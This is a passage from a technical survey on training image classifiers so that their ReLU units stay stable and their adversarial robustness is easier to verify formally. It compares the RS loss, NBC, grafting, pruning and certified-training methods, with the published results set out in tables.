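The other four settings leave a similar uncertainty, because in each one the possible range for the RS loss network lies entirely inside the control's range. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, for example, the range is 80.68% to 81.70% for the RS loss network and 77.99% to 83.83% for the control. The five comparisons therefore establish that the verifier could prove more within 120 seconds with the RS loss, but not whether the loss made a network more or less robust. In that MNIST setting, a faster verifier or a longer limit could raise provable accuracy by up to 5.8 points for the control but only 1.0 point for the RS loss network.

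### Larger networks and certified training

Xiao and colleagues also trained a larger network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 512 units. On MNIST, it has ten times as many ReLUs as the small network. They used plain interval arithmetic in training because of memory limits, and tested only the first 1,000 images because verification was slow.

They compared provable accuracy with the published results of three certified training methods: DiffAI, one by Wong and colleagues, and one by Dvijotham and colleagues. They ran Wong and colleagues' code themselves for MNIST at ε = 0.2, where none of the three methods had a published result. The last column gives the best certified result in each setting.

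| Setting | RS loss, small | RS loss, large | Best certified training result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.33% | 95.60% | 96.60% (DiffAI) |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 89.79% | 89.10% | 80.29% (Wong) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 80.68% | 59.60% | 82.00% (DiffAI) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.93% | 41.40% | 53.89% (Wong) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.27% | 19.80% | 35.20% (DiffAI) |

The larger network did better than the small one only on MNIST at ε = 0.1. In that setting, an average of just 119.5 units per image were not provably stable, and no image timed out. At ε = 0.3, 24.1% of images timed out, which explains most of the drop to 59.60%. Building the program took between 157 and 402 seconds per image on average, far longer than solving it. Xiao and colleagues did not verify a large network trained without the RS loss, so its effect on provable accuracy at this size is unknown.

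"Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability" describes its MNIST results at ε = 0.2 and 0.3 as the best yet. Its comparison table lists a higher figure for DiffAI at 0.3, but that figure comes from only 500 images and has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the two are effectively tied. At 0.2 the paper's lead is large, but the only comparison is with one competing model, which was trained for the same paper.

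On CIFAR-10, certified training was clearly ahead. In the 8/255 comparison, DiffAI's network led by 15 points in provable accuracy and also had higher test accuracy, 54.20% against 40.45%. Its radius was slightly smaller, at 7.65/255, but this is unlikely to account for the lead in provable accuracy. Xiao and colleagues claim that the RS loss has the advantage of flexibility, since it can be added to any training procedure and should help any exact verifier. The certified methods of the time often worked well only with the particular bounds used in training.

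### Later tests on deeper networks

Many deeper networks use batch normalisation, which standardises each channel's pre-activations and then multiplies them by a learned factor γ. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, found that the RS loss had little effect in such networks. They point out that the loss's gradient reaches γ and disturbs training. This could happen because the loss depends on scale, so reducing γ lowers the loss of an unstable unit without making it stable. Their modified loss divides $ul$ by $\gamma^2$ and blocks the gradient to γ.

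Li and colleagues tested both versions on adversarially trained seven-layer networks after removing about 97% of the convolutional weights. They ran β-CROWN on 200 images each from CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing).

| Provable accuracy | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning alone | 39.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| With RS loss | 37.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% |
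| With modified loss | 41.5% | 33.5% | 25.0% |

Adding the RS loss never helped here. Most of the differences are a few images from a single training run, so they are weak evidence that the modified loss is better. They do suggest that the original loss adds little once pruning has removed most of the weights.

Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, compared the RS loss with a loss based on $u/(u-l)$, which does not change when both bounds shrink by the same factor. They used adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, in which they had already replaced some of the ReLUs with linear functions, and a current verifier, α,β-CROWN. With the same ReLUs replaced, the RS loss left 5.83% of units unstable, provable accuracy was 49.7%, and verification took 38.0 seconds on average. With the alternative loss, 2.94% of units were unstable, provable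 accuracy was 50.6%, and verification took 26.5 seconds on average.

The RS loss network was more accurate on unaltered images, at 71.55% against 69.14% for the alternative, so the alternative was not better on every measure. Han and Kim do not report results for a matching network trained with neither loss, so their results do not isolate the effect of the RS loss.

Liu and colleagues raise the separate concern that a network trained with the RS loss may be harder to verify at a larger ε, because the loss uses bounds computed at one radius and those bounds shift when the radius changes. The loss also pushes slightly on units that are already stable, which gives some protection, but this push fades quickly as their bounds move away from zero.

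## Other training methods that reduce unstable units

Liu and colleagues proposed neuron behaviour consistency (NBC), an alternative to the RS loss that needs no bounds. It compares each layer's pre-activations at a training image and at a nearby perturbed image, and rewards agreement between them. Other researchers have shifted units' biases directly, removed weights or whole units, or replaced ReLUs with linear functions.

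### Rewarding matching activation states

Ideally, NBC would count the hidden units whose pre-activations have the same sign at $x$ and at a perturbed image $x'$. That count has no useful gradient, so Liu and colleagues replaced it with the cosine similarity between each layer's two vectors of pre-activations. With $p(x)$ for the predicted class probabilities, the consistency score is

$$S(x, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{L-1} \frac{1}{\gamma_i} \cdot \frac{\hat z_i(x) \cdot \hat z_i(x')}{\|\hat z_i(x)\|_2 \, \|\hat z_i(x')\|_2} \; - \; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x')\big),$$

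and training minimises the average of

$$L(\theta, x, y) - \beta \min_{x' \in \mathrm{Adv}(x)} S(x, x') .$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term measures how much the two predictions differ. The factor $\gamma_i$ is 2 for the smallest hidden layer, 4 for the next smallest, and so on, so small layers count most. A ten-step search like PGD looks for the $x'$ with the lowest score.

Cosine similarity does not change when all of a layer's pre-activations shrink by the same factor, so training cannot reduce this loss just by shrinking them, as it can with the RS loss. However, cosine similarity only roughly measures whether signs match. If two units' pre-activations change from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1), one unit switches, but the similarity is still 0.9998. If they change from (1, 1) to (1, 0.01), neither unit switches, but the similarity falls to 0.71.

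Liu and colleagues claim that NBC networks stay easy to verify as the radius grows. To test this, they trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 and ran α,β-CROWN at three radii on 1,000 test images, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The small network in the table has the same layer sizes as Xiao and colleagues' small network, and the large one has 48,064 ReLUs.

| Network | Test radius | Provably stable, RS loss | Proved robust, RS loss | Provably stable, NBC | Proved robust, NBC |
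|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 68.0% | 96.4% | 84.7% | 97.2% |
| Small | 0.2 | 25.2% | 79.0% | 64.5% | 92.2% |
| Small | 0.3 | 2.4% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 60.1% |
| Large | 0.1 | 48.4% | 86.0% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| Large | 0.2 | 4.3% | 1.5% | 68.7% | 46.3% |
| Large | 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.5% | 0.0% |

NBC kept far more units provably stable at every radius, with test accuracy within 0.3 points of the RS loss networks. No test radius exceeded the training radius, so the experiment does not show how NBC networks behave at larger radii. The verifier proved nothing for the large network at ε = 0.3, where about 22,800 units were still undecided.

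The RS loss networks in this test were also much weaker than the originals. With the same layer sizes and radius, Xiao and colleagues' network had a provable accuracy of about 81%, and even their control reached 78%. Liu and colleagues used the published hyperparameters, but apparently not the ℓ1 penalty or the pruning in the original recipe. The table therefore shows that NBC beats the RS loss on its own, but it is not evidence that NBC beats the full recipe, whose provable accuracy on the small network was about 20 points higher than NBC's.

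Combining the two losses gave higher provable accuracy than either alone. After 200 epochs with the RS loss and 200 more with both, the small network's provable accuracy at ε = 0.3 was 79.4%. The large network reached 38.9%, whereas neither loss alone had led to any proofs for it. Compared with the RS loss alone, test accuracy fell by 3.5 points on the small network and 0.5 on the large one.

A second experiment is easier to interpret because the networks have similar accuracy. Liu and colleagues took ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks and fine-tuned copies of each with different methods at ε = 2/255. One method was TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's predictions on the original and perturbed images. NBC without its hidden-layer terms would be much the same as TRADES.

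| Network | Measure | TRADES | RS loss | NBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Test accuracy | 69.8% | 69.3% | 69.0% |
| Small | Provably stable units | 53.0% | 60.9% | 77.6% |
| Small | Images proved robust | 38.5% | 44.5% | 46.0% |
| Large | Test accuracy | 77.6% | 78.0% | 77.0% |
| Large | Provably stable units | 27.7% | 21.9% | 80.1% |
| Large | Images proved robust | 5.5% | 2.5% | 25.6% |

On the small network, training with NBC gave only three more proofs than training with the RS loss, out of 200 images. On the large network, NBC gave 51 proofs and the RS loss gave 5. The KL term alone is unlikely to explain the larger gap, because TRADES has a similar term and gave only 11 proofs.

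Increasing the share of stable units did not always increase the share of images proved robust. In a test on 50 CIFAR-10 images, raising β from 3 to 9 increased the share of provably stable units from 60.9% to 74.3%, but the share of images proved robust fell from 34% to 32%, and test accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.0%.

### Eighteen training algorithms on three verifiers

These results all come from one verifier. In 2024, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, in *Training for Verification*, compared 18 training algorithms on three: α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum. Each algorithm combined one of three ways to make units stable with one of six ways to estimate their ranges. Besides the RS loss, they tested two new methods:

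- **Bias shaping** changes a unit's bias just enough to bring the nearer bound to zero. A unit with an estimated range of −0.2 to 2.2 has 0.2 added to its bias, which makes it stably active.
- **Stable pruning** looks for unstable units whose upper bound is only slightly above zero, and sets their weights and biases to zero.

At intervals during training, both methods act on at most 5% of the unstable units at a time, so the rest of the network can adjust to each change.

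Two of the six estimates use sampled pre-activations, one from the current batch of training images and one from perturbed copies of those images. The other four are computed bounds, ranging from plain interval arithmetic through symbolic intervals (which track how each unit depends on the input) to linear bounds with optimised slopes.

Xu and colleagues trained each network five times, apparently without adversarial training, and gave each verifier 50 problems per network with a limit of 300 seconds. They had found that verifiers could solve 89% of the problems from the 2022 verification competition within 30 seconds, so they chose harder ones. Their radii were 0.012 to 0.020 on MNIST and 0.0018 to 0.0026 on CIFAR-10, near the point where proofs and counterexamples were about equally common. These radii are far smaller than the usual ones for adversarially trained networks.

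The table shows the best result for each architecture without a loss of test accuracy.

| Architecture | Best method | Increase in share of stable units |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 256 | RS loss with interval arithmetic | More than 26 points |
| MNIST, six hidden layers of 256 | RS loss with symbolic intervals | 55 points |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | Stable pruning | About 1 point |

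The RS loss did best on both MNIST networks, even though Xu and colleagues used its published weight and tuned only their own two methods. On the convolutional network, nearly all units were already stable at such small radii, so there was little room for improvement. Bias shaping added another 7 points on the two-layer network, but test accuracy fell by just over 1 point.

The benefit differed by verifier. α,β-CROWN and nnenum solved up to 5.92 times as many problems on stabilised networks, with no loss of network accuracy. MN-BaB had already solved all 50 problems on each ordinary MNIST network, so stabilisation could only make it faster. It ran 14 times as fast on the two-layer network trained with the RS loss and interval arithmetic, and more than 30 times as fast when Xu and colleagues accepted a loss of about 1 point in accuracy. MN-BaB could not handle the convolutional network.

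A problem counts as solved when the verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample, so these figures measure how easily a verifier reaches an answer, not how robust the networks are. The better results did not require the tightest bounds. Using the RS loss with optimised linear bounds made training take more than five times as long on the two-layer network and was impractical on the convolutional one.

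### Replacing ReLUs with lines

*Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions $a\hat z + b$, where each unit learns its own slope $a$ and intercept $b$. These units cannot be unstable because they have no ReLU, so the verifier can represent them exactly, without a triangle relaxation or a case split.

The method starts from a network trained with a form of adversarial training that takes little compute, and gives every unit two scores between 0 and 1. The instability score $r_u$ ranks units by the number of images around which they are unstable. The significance score $r_s$ ranks them by the size of the loss gradient at their outputs, as a measure of how much the network relies on them. The method picks the units with the highest values of $c\,r_u - r_s$, lowering $c$ from 2 to 0 as it picks more, and then fine-tunes all the weights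 along with the new slopes and intercepts.

The table shows the effect of grafting half of the units, with ε set to 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on the other datasets. Chen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 images with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

| Network | Unstable units | Provable accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 layers | 31.3% → 5.9% | 0.1% → 82.3% | 97.1% → 92.7% | 99.3% → 98.7% |
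| SVHN, 7 layers | 10.8% → 3.1% | 16.7% → 57.8% | 75.7% → 63.9% | 89.7% → 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 15.9% → 5.4% | 37.4% → 50.4% | 62.2% → 58.8% | 80.0% → 74.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 17.8% → 4.3% | 1.3% → 39.1% | 68.1% → 47.7% | 84.9% → 62.2% |

Grafting raised provable accuracy in every case, but it probably made the networks less robust. For the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, true robust accuracy was between about 1% and 68% before grafting and between about 39% and 48% after it. The lower limit rose because proofs became easier, while the upper limit fell by 20 points. Grafting also made it possible to verify a network with 17 million parameters, which had been too large for the verifier's 48 GB of memory. This network reached a provable accuracy of 28.3%, but grafting reduced its test accuracy from 90.7% to 62.6%.

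Provable accuracy depended heavily on which units were grafted. When Chen and colleagues grafted a random half of the units in the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, provable accuracy was 3.9%. Choosing units by low significance alone gave 2.1%, and choosing by instability alone gave 38.7%, almost as high as with the combined score. Including significance mainly helped test accuracy, which was 62.2% with the combined score and 59.4% with instability alone.

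Han and Kim argue that training should remove the largest approximation errors rather than as many unstable units as possible. They start at the last hidden layer and work backwards, selecting units with a large $|w|(u - l)$, where $w$ is a weight leading to a selected unit in the next layer. A wide range $u - l$ and a large outgoing weight both let a unit's error spread further. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, with the RS loss in both cases, this selection raised provable accuracy from 41.3% to 49.7% but lowered test accuracy from 77.0% to 71.6%.

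In some of Han and Kim's comparisons, the network with more unstable units had the higher provable accuracy. On the four-layer network at ε = 8/255, the original method left 12.35% of units unstable and gave a provable accuracy of 4.7%, while their selection left 14.27% unstable and gave 15.7%. On MNIST, their selection with their own stability loss left only 0.25% of units unstable, against 5.05% for the original method with the RS loss. Its provable accuracy was lower, at 81.8% against 95.3%, because the network was less robust, with an accuracy under PGD attack of 86.7% against 97.7%.

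However, the selection rule did not always matter much. In one test on the four-layer network at ε = 2/255, grafting the units with the lowest scores gave 51.7%, and grafting those with the highest gave 52.0%. Without the stability loss, Han and Kim's method reached 51.6% on the same network, while two recent certified training methods reached 57.0% and 58.3%. Grafting took much less training time, 39 minutes against about 184.

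### Pruning for verifiability

Pruning removes weights or whole units. In interval arithmetic, the width of a unit's range is the sum of its input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of a weight. If the input bounds stay the same, deleting a weight can therefore only narrow the range. Li and colleagues compared several pruning methods, including the standard one, which repeatedly removes the smallest weights, resets the rest to their initial values and retrains. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, pruning raised provable accuracy by 12.5 to 24.5 percentage points.

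Only part of the benefit of pruning comes from stable units. Removing very small weights made Xiao and colleagues' MNIST network much easier to verify but barely changed its number of undecided units. A sparser problem may be easier for a mixed-integer solver.

Removing a unit is a special case of grafting, with slope and intercept both set to zero. Chen and colleagues tested this on the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, using the same scores to choose the units. Provable accuracy rose from 37.4% to 48.4% when the chosen units were removed, and to 50.4% when they were replaced with learned lines. Most of the gain therefore came from eliminating well-chosen ReLUs.

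Pruning rules that ignore stability can lead to low provable accuracy. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues removed the half of the activations with the smallest values. This left 7.4% of units unstable, not far above the 5.9% left by grafting, but provable accuracy was 4.2%, compared with 82.3% for grafting. The pruned network still had 96.3% accuracy under PGD attack, so it was probably robust but hard to verify.

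### Penalising the relaxation itself

Tsay's 2026 study, which compared the RS loss with a distance penalty, also tested two penalties that do not use the sign of a pre-activation. One is the average width $u - l$ over all hidden units. Widths multiply from layer to layer, so narrowing the ranges in early layers also narrows those in later layers. This penalty cut the average number of unstable units from 75 to between 32 and 43 in networks with 75 hidden units that approximated two of the test functions.

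The other penalty measures how loose the triangle relaxation is at a training point. For a fixed input, the real network has only one output, but the relaxed network allows a range. Tsay solves a linear program to find how far the relaxed output can be from the real one, then uses the solution to compute a gradient. This made training take roughly 5 to 10 times as long.

Optimising over the deepest networks trained without the penalty always hit the 1,800-second time limit. The width penalty brought most solving times on the two simpler functions below one second. Its weakest setting also lowered the average test error, but stronger settings raised it. The speedups may not carry over to image classifiers, which have far more inputs.

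### Bounds, samples and changes to the network

A penalty on computed bounds covers every allowed input, but if the bounds are loose, it also penalizes units that are already stable. Sampling can miss unstable units. Suppose two units have pre-activations $0.5 + t$ and $0.5 - t$, where $t$ is 0 at the original image and ranges from −1 to 1 over the perturbation set. Both units are unstable, but no single input turns both off. NBC compares states at one perturbed image per training step, so each comparison misses at least one of the two sign changes, while a verifier must account for both.

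NBC worked despite missing sign changes, as Liu and colleagues showed by counting stable units with a verifier's bounds. Xu and colleagues compared sampled and computed estimates more directly by using both in the same training methods. The best results came from interval arithmetic, symbolic intervals or the pre-activations on the training batch, depending on the verifier and the problem. Sampling can thus compete with computed bounds in training, at least at small radii.

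Grafting uses estimated bounds only to choose which units to make linear. Once a unit is linear, it stays linear at every input and every radius, whatever bounds a verifier uses. However, the verifier must support networks that mix ReLUs with linear units, and the network loses some of its ability to fit the data.

Duong and colleagues note that methods that build in stability do not verify the original network. Training with a stability penalty changes its weights, and grafting or pruning changes its structure as well. Anyone who needs a proof about a network already in use would have to replace it first or use a verifier such as VeriStable, which looks for stable units in the unmodified network.

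## Stable units in networks trained against certified bounds

Certified training makes many units stable even though its loss has no term for stability. The most common version, interval bound propagation (IBP), uses interval arithmetic to compute a lower bound on the gap between the true class's logit and each other class's logit. Training then minimises the ordinary loss, calculated with every gap set to its lower bound. The real gaps can't be smaller, so the loss calculated this way is an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

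### Why the interval loss favours inactive units

In interval arithmetic, the widths of a unit's inputs add up and never cancel, so a wide interval in any layer widens the intervals in later layers and lowers the bounds on the logit gaps. Shrinking all the weights would narrow the intervals but also shrink the gaps, so training has to make the intervals narrow relative to the differences that separate the classes, and narrow intervals straddle zero less often.

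A unit's state also affects how much of its pre-activation interval's width it passes on. In this example, that width is always 0.4 and only the bias changes.

| Pre-activation interval | State | Output interval | Output width |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to −0.1 | Stably inactive | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 to 0.1 | Unstable | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.1 to 0.3 | Unstable | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Stably active | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.4 |

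A stably inactive unit loosens the certified bounds least because it passes on no interval width. A stably active unit passes on its whole interval, so it loosens them more than an unstable unit does. Lowering the bias of an unstable unit narrows its output interval, and raising the bias widens it. The RS loss, by contrast, pushes a unit towards whichever stable state is closer.

Each active unit widens the bounds, so training that only minimized their width would make every unit inactive. But the network needs some active units to classify anything. A unit that is off for every image carries no information, while a stably active unit that supports the true class can raise the lower bound on a logit gap.

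### Too many inactive units

*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang et al., 2021) found that IBP training produces far more inactive units than active ones. Too many inactive units waste capacity, and because they block gradients, they are hard to reactivate. The imbalance was worse with a short warmup, the phase in which ε rises from zero to its target. Earlier methods had trained for 2,000 to 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10, partly to allow a long warmup.

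A related problem is that intervals explode at the start of training. If each unit in a layer has $n$ inputs, the average output width grows from one layer to the next by a factor of

$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|w| ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}|w|$ is the average absolute value of a weight and the half appears because, on average, a ReLU halves the width of an interval distributed symmetrically around zero. With a standard initialisation this factor is $\sqrt{n}/4$, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$, which makes the factor exactly 1.

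They also put batch normalisation after every convolutional and fully connected layer. This shifts pre-activations towards zero, so fewer units end up far on the inactive side. Finally, they add two regularisers during warmup. One penalises intervals that are much wider than those at the input. The other balances active and inactive units. If $c_j$ is the centre of unit $j$'s pre-activation interval, it computes for each layer

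$$\frac{\sum_{\text{active}} c_j}{-\sum_{\text{inactive}} c_j}$$

and adds a penalty when this ratio is below 0.5 or above 2. A similar ratio compares the two groups' contributions to the variance of the centres. Both regularisers fade to zero as ε reaches its target.

The table gives results for a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over five runs of 160 epochs. The proofs use interval arithmetic alone.

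| Changes to IBP training | Test accuracy | Provable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.92% | 30.57% |
| Batch normalisation | 46.20% | 32.99% |
| Batch normalisation and initialisation | 45.41% | 32.37% |
| Batch normalisation and both regularisers | 47.55% | 33.66% |
| All | 48.28% | 34.42% |

Batch normalisation gave the largest single gain. The new initialisation helped only when combined with the regularisers. Removing only the balancing regulariser lowered provable accuracy from 34.42% to 33.26%, so balance seems to have an effect of its own.

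With all the changes except batch normalisation, 90.6% of units were stably inactive and 7.4% stably active. Adding batch normalisation changed these shares to 75.9% and 21.3%. The share of unstable units rose slightly, from 2.1% to 2.8%, but provable accuracy also rose by more than four points, even with the loosest bounds in common use.

Adding an explicit stability term to certified training may not help much. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Lee and colleagues that found no improvement from adding one such term, the RS loss.

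### Active and inactive units at different radii

Tjeng and colleagues counted active and inactive units separately in their MNIST networks. The table gives averages per test image for the small convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs.

| Training | ε | Stably active | Stably inactive | Not provably stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with ℓ1 penalty | 0.1 | 3,383.30 | 874.80 | 545.90 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 1,552.52 | 3,130.30 | 121.18 |
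| Certified | 0.2 | 3,202.67 | 1,485.82 | 115.51 |
| Certified | 0.3 | 3,991.38 | 661.72 | 150.90 |
| Certified | 0.4 | 4,352.60 | 278.78 | 172.63 |

At ε = 0.1, 65% of the certified network's units were inactive, compared with 18% of the adversarially trained network's. This looks like the bias toward inactive units in IBP training. The pattern reversed at larger radii, and at ε = 0.4, 91% of the certified network's units were active. Active units were also the majority in a larger certified MNIST network at ε = 0.1 (63%) and in a certified CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units at 8/255 (89%).

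One reason is probably that these networks were trained with bounds from linear programs rather than with IBP. Linear programs represent a stably active unit exactly. Such a unit still passes on the perturbation, but the effects of several active units can cancel, which can't happen in interval arithmetic. Shi and colleagues saw a similar difference with CROWN-IBP, which adds CROWN's linear bounds during warmup. In one setting, about 19% of units in the CROWN-IBP network were active without any balancing regulariser, more than with their improved IBP.

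This doesn't explain why the small network for ε = 0.1 was mostly inactive. That network was a published model, while Tjeng and colleagues apparently trained the other three themselves, so differences in training could matter as much as the radius. The networks also differ in accuracy, with the one for ε = 0.4 misclassifying 26% of unaltered images, compared with 2% for the one for ε = 0.1.

### Over-regularisation

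Interval training also restricts how units can work together. Consider a unit with weights $w_k$ on a layer of stably active units, which in turn have weights $v_{kj}$ on the pixels. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the unit's exact range and its interval extend on either side of their centre by

$$\epsilon\sum_j \Big|\sum_k w_k v_{kj}\Big| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \epsilon\sum_j \sum_k |w_k|\,|v_{kj}| .$$

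These are equal only if, for each pixel $j$, all the nonzero products $w_k v_{kj}$ have the same sign. A network with tight intervals therefore can't subtract one hidden feature from another if both respond in the same direction to the same pixel. Many useful classifiers need such subtractions, so training that rules them out lowers accuracy, an effect researchers call over-regularisation.

Mao and colleagues measured propagation tightness, the ratio of the exact width to the interval width in a linear approximation of the network. At the smaller radii on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with lower tightness consistently had higher provable accuracy, and the best had a tightness close to zero. At the larger radii, all the networks had higher tightness, and the relationship was much less clear.

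In *Improve Certified Training with Signal-to-Noise Ratio Loss*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) try to reduce over-regularisation by addressing each unit's variance and stability together. They design losses that lower variance and raise stability, based on the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the strength of a signal with its unwanted variation. The analogy suits stability because a unit whose interval has centre $c$ and half-width $r$ is provably stable exactly when $|c|/r \ge 1$. Training can therefore stabilise a unit by increasing $|c|$ as well as by reducing $r$, but a loss that penalises only width does not reward an increase in $|c|$.

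Wei and colleagues report better results than existing methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In adversarial training, they also found a link between neuron variance and robustness, and their approach improved the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy. These findings support considering variance as well as stability, but they do not establish that extra stable units caused the gains.

### Mixing adversarial and interval losses

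Another way to weaken the regularisation is to use less of the interval loss. The simplest such method, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the loss under PGD attack and the IBP loss:

$$(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \kappa\, L_{\text{IBP}}, \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1 .$$

Setting κ = 0 gives adversarial training, and κ = 1 gives IBP. For values in between, the loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove robustness. A branch-and-bound verifier, which does not depend on how the network was trained, provides the proofs after training. In their tuned benchmark, Mao and colleagues used κ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and κ = 0.5 at 8/255.

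Other methods find different compromises between the same two losses:

- **SABR** uses PGD to find a damaging input and computes intervals only over a small box near it. At 2/255, the benchmark's box had a tenth of the training radius.
- **TAPS** uses intervals for the first part of the network and a PGD attack for the rest, so that errors in opposite directions partly cancel. STAPS combines this with SABR's small box.
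- **CC-IBP** averages the logit gaps under attack with their interval lower bounds, then computes a single loss from the result.

IBP-R is closer to the RS loss. It adds a penalty to adversarial training that is proportional to $u|l|$, summed over the units whose interval bounds straddle zero. For each unit, $u|l|$ is twice the area of the triangle relaxation. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran IBP-R on a modern seven-layer network at 2/255 and obtained an average provable accuracy of 60.84%, within three points of the 63.51% for CC-IBP, a leading mixed loss. IBP-R did much worse at 8/255.

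### Current results

The best recent methods start from an adversarially trained network, the teacher, which is accurate and hard to fool but nearly impossible to verify. De Palma's CC-Dist trains a second network, the student, with the CC-IBP loss plus a term for matching the teacher's last hidden layer. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the verifier proved 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images robust for the teacher and 64.4% for the student. The teacher was still more accurate under AutoAttack, at 73.26% against 70.71%.

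*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which uses the teacher's class probabilities instead. It replaces the PGD loss in the weighted average with a penalty on the difference between the student's probabilities on an attacked image and the teacher's on the original. This penalty has a finite target, whereas ordinary adversarial training rewards larger margins without limit.

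The table compares provable accuracies for ReLU networks. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of photographs, each 64 by 64 pixels.

| Setting | IBP | MTL-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.26% | 98.37% | – | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.80% | 93.90% | – | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99% | 64.41% | 64.60% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28% | 35.41% | 35.52% | 35.84% |
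| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82% | 27.73% | 27.88% | 28.19% |

AD-CERT has the highest figure in every row, but its lead over earlier mixed methods is less than a point. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-Dist in a shared setup, where CC-Dist reached 59.80% at 2/255. They used settings chosen for AD-CERT and acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist might narrow the gap. De Palma found an average of 64.43% for CC-Dist across six runs of his own, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.24 points.

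At least at small radii, switching from pure IBP to a mixed loss matters far more than which mixed loss is used. On CIFAR-10, the switch added more than eight points at 2/255 but almost nothing at 8/255. SortNet, which uses distance functions instead of ReLUs, reaches 40.39% at 8/255. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations in this setting.

### Are the most accurate certified networks the most stable?

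Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable units in six certified CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255. In the table, the lower end of each range comes from random perturbations and the upper end from interval bounds. The last two columns give the share of test images proved robust by interval arithmetic alone and by the full procedure, which includes branch and bound.

| Training | Test accuracy | Unstable units | Intervals alone | Full procedure |
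|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 0.97–1.26% | 54.22% | 55.99% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 1.00–1.68% | 28.22% | 61.27% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 1.16–1.69% | 49.92% | 57.11% |
| STAPS | 77.05% | 1.32–2.64% | 0.72% | 64.21% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 1.37–2.82% | 12.12% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 1.53–3.42% | 0.62% | 64.41% |

Across these six networks, provable accuracy tended to rise with the share of unstable units (rank correlation 0.89), from its lowest value in the most stable network to its highest in the least stable. The sample is small, covers only one radius, and includes only very stable networks. But each network has roughly 230,000 ReLUs, so the difference between 1.26% and 3.42% unstable is about 5,000 units.

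The extra unstable units made proofs harder. For MTL-IBP, interval arithmetic alone proved robustness on almost no images, and even after branch and bound, 3.3% of images had neither a proof of robustness nor a known adversarial example, compared with 0.1% for IBP. MTL-IBP still had higher certified accuracy because it was robust on many more images, and branch and bound could prove most of them robust.

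This trade-off has a limit. As Melis and colleagues reduced the weight on the interval loss in steps from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images and under attack kept rising, but provable accuracy peaked and then fell sharply.

The number of inactive units is also a poor guide to accuracy. Mao and colleagues measured the share of units that each unaltered image activates. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, networks trained with TAPS and MTL-IBP had fewer active units than those trained with IBP, but higher provable accuracy. At ε = 0.3, they had more active units than the IBP networks, and their provable accuracy was again slightly higher. Even in a network with ordinary training, an MNIST image activates only 43% of units, so a large number of inactive units does not necessarily mean that a network is wasting capacity.

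## What stability does and does not imply about a classifier

Stability is different from both robustness and ease of proof. Among the certified networks that Mao and colleagues measured, those with more unstable units tended to have higher provable accuracy. In one special case, however, stability completely settles whether a network is robust.

### When every unit is stable

Suppose a verifier has proved that every hidden unit is stable over the perturbation set around $x$. Let $D_i$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each stably active unit in layer $i$ and a 0 for each stably inactive one. Then for every $x'$ in the set,

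$$f(x') = f(x) + (x'-x)J, \qquad J = W_1D_1W_2D_2\cdots D_{L-1}W_L .$$

The network is affine on the set, meaning that its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. For a rival class $c$, let $a_c$ be column $y$ of $J$ minus column $c$. A perturbation changes the gap between the two logits by $(x'-x)\cdot a_c$, so it can lower the gap by at most $\epsilon\|a_c\|_1$, just as for the pre-activation of a first-layer unit. The network is therefore robust at $x$ exactly when

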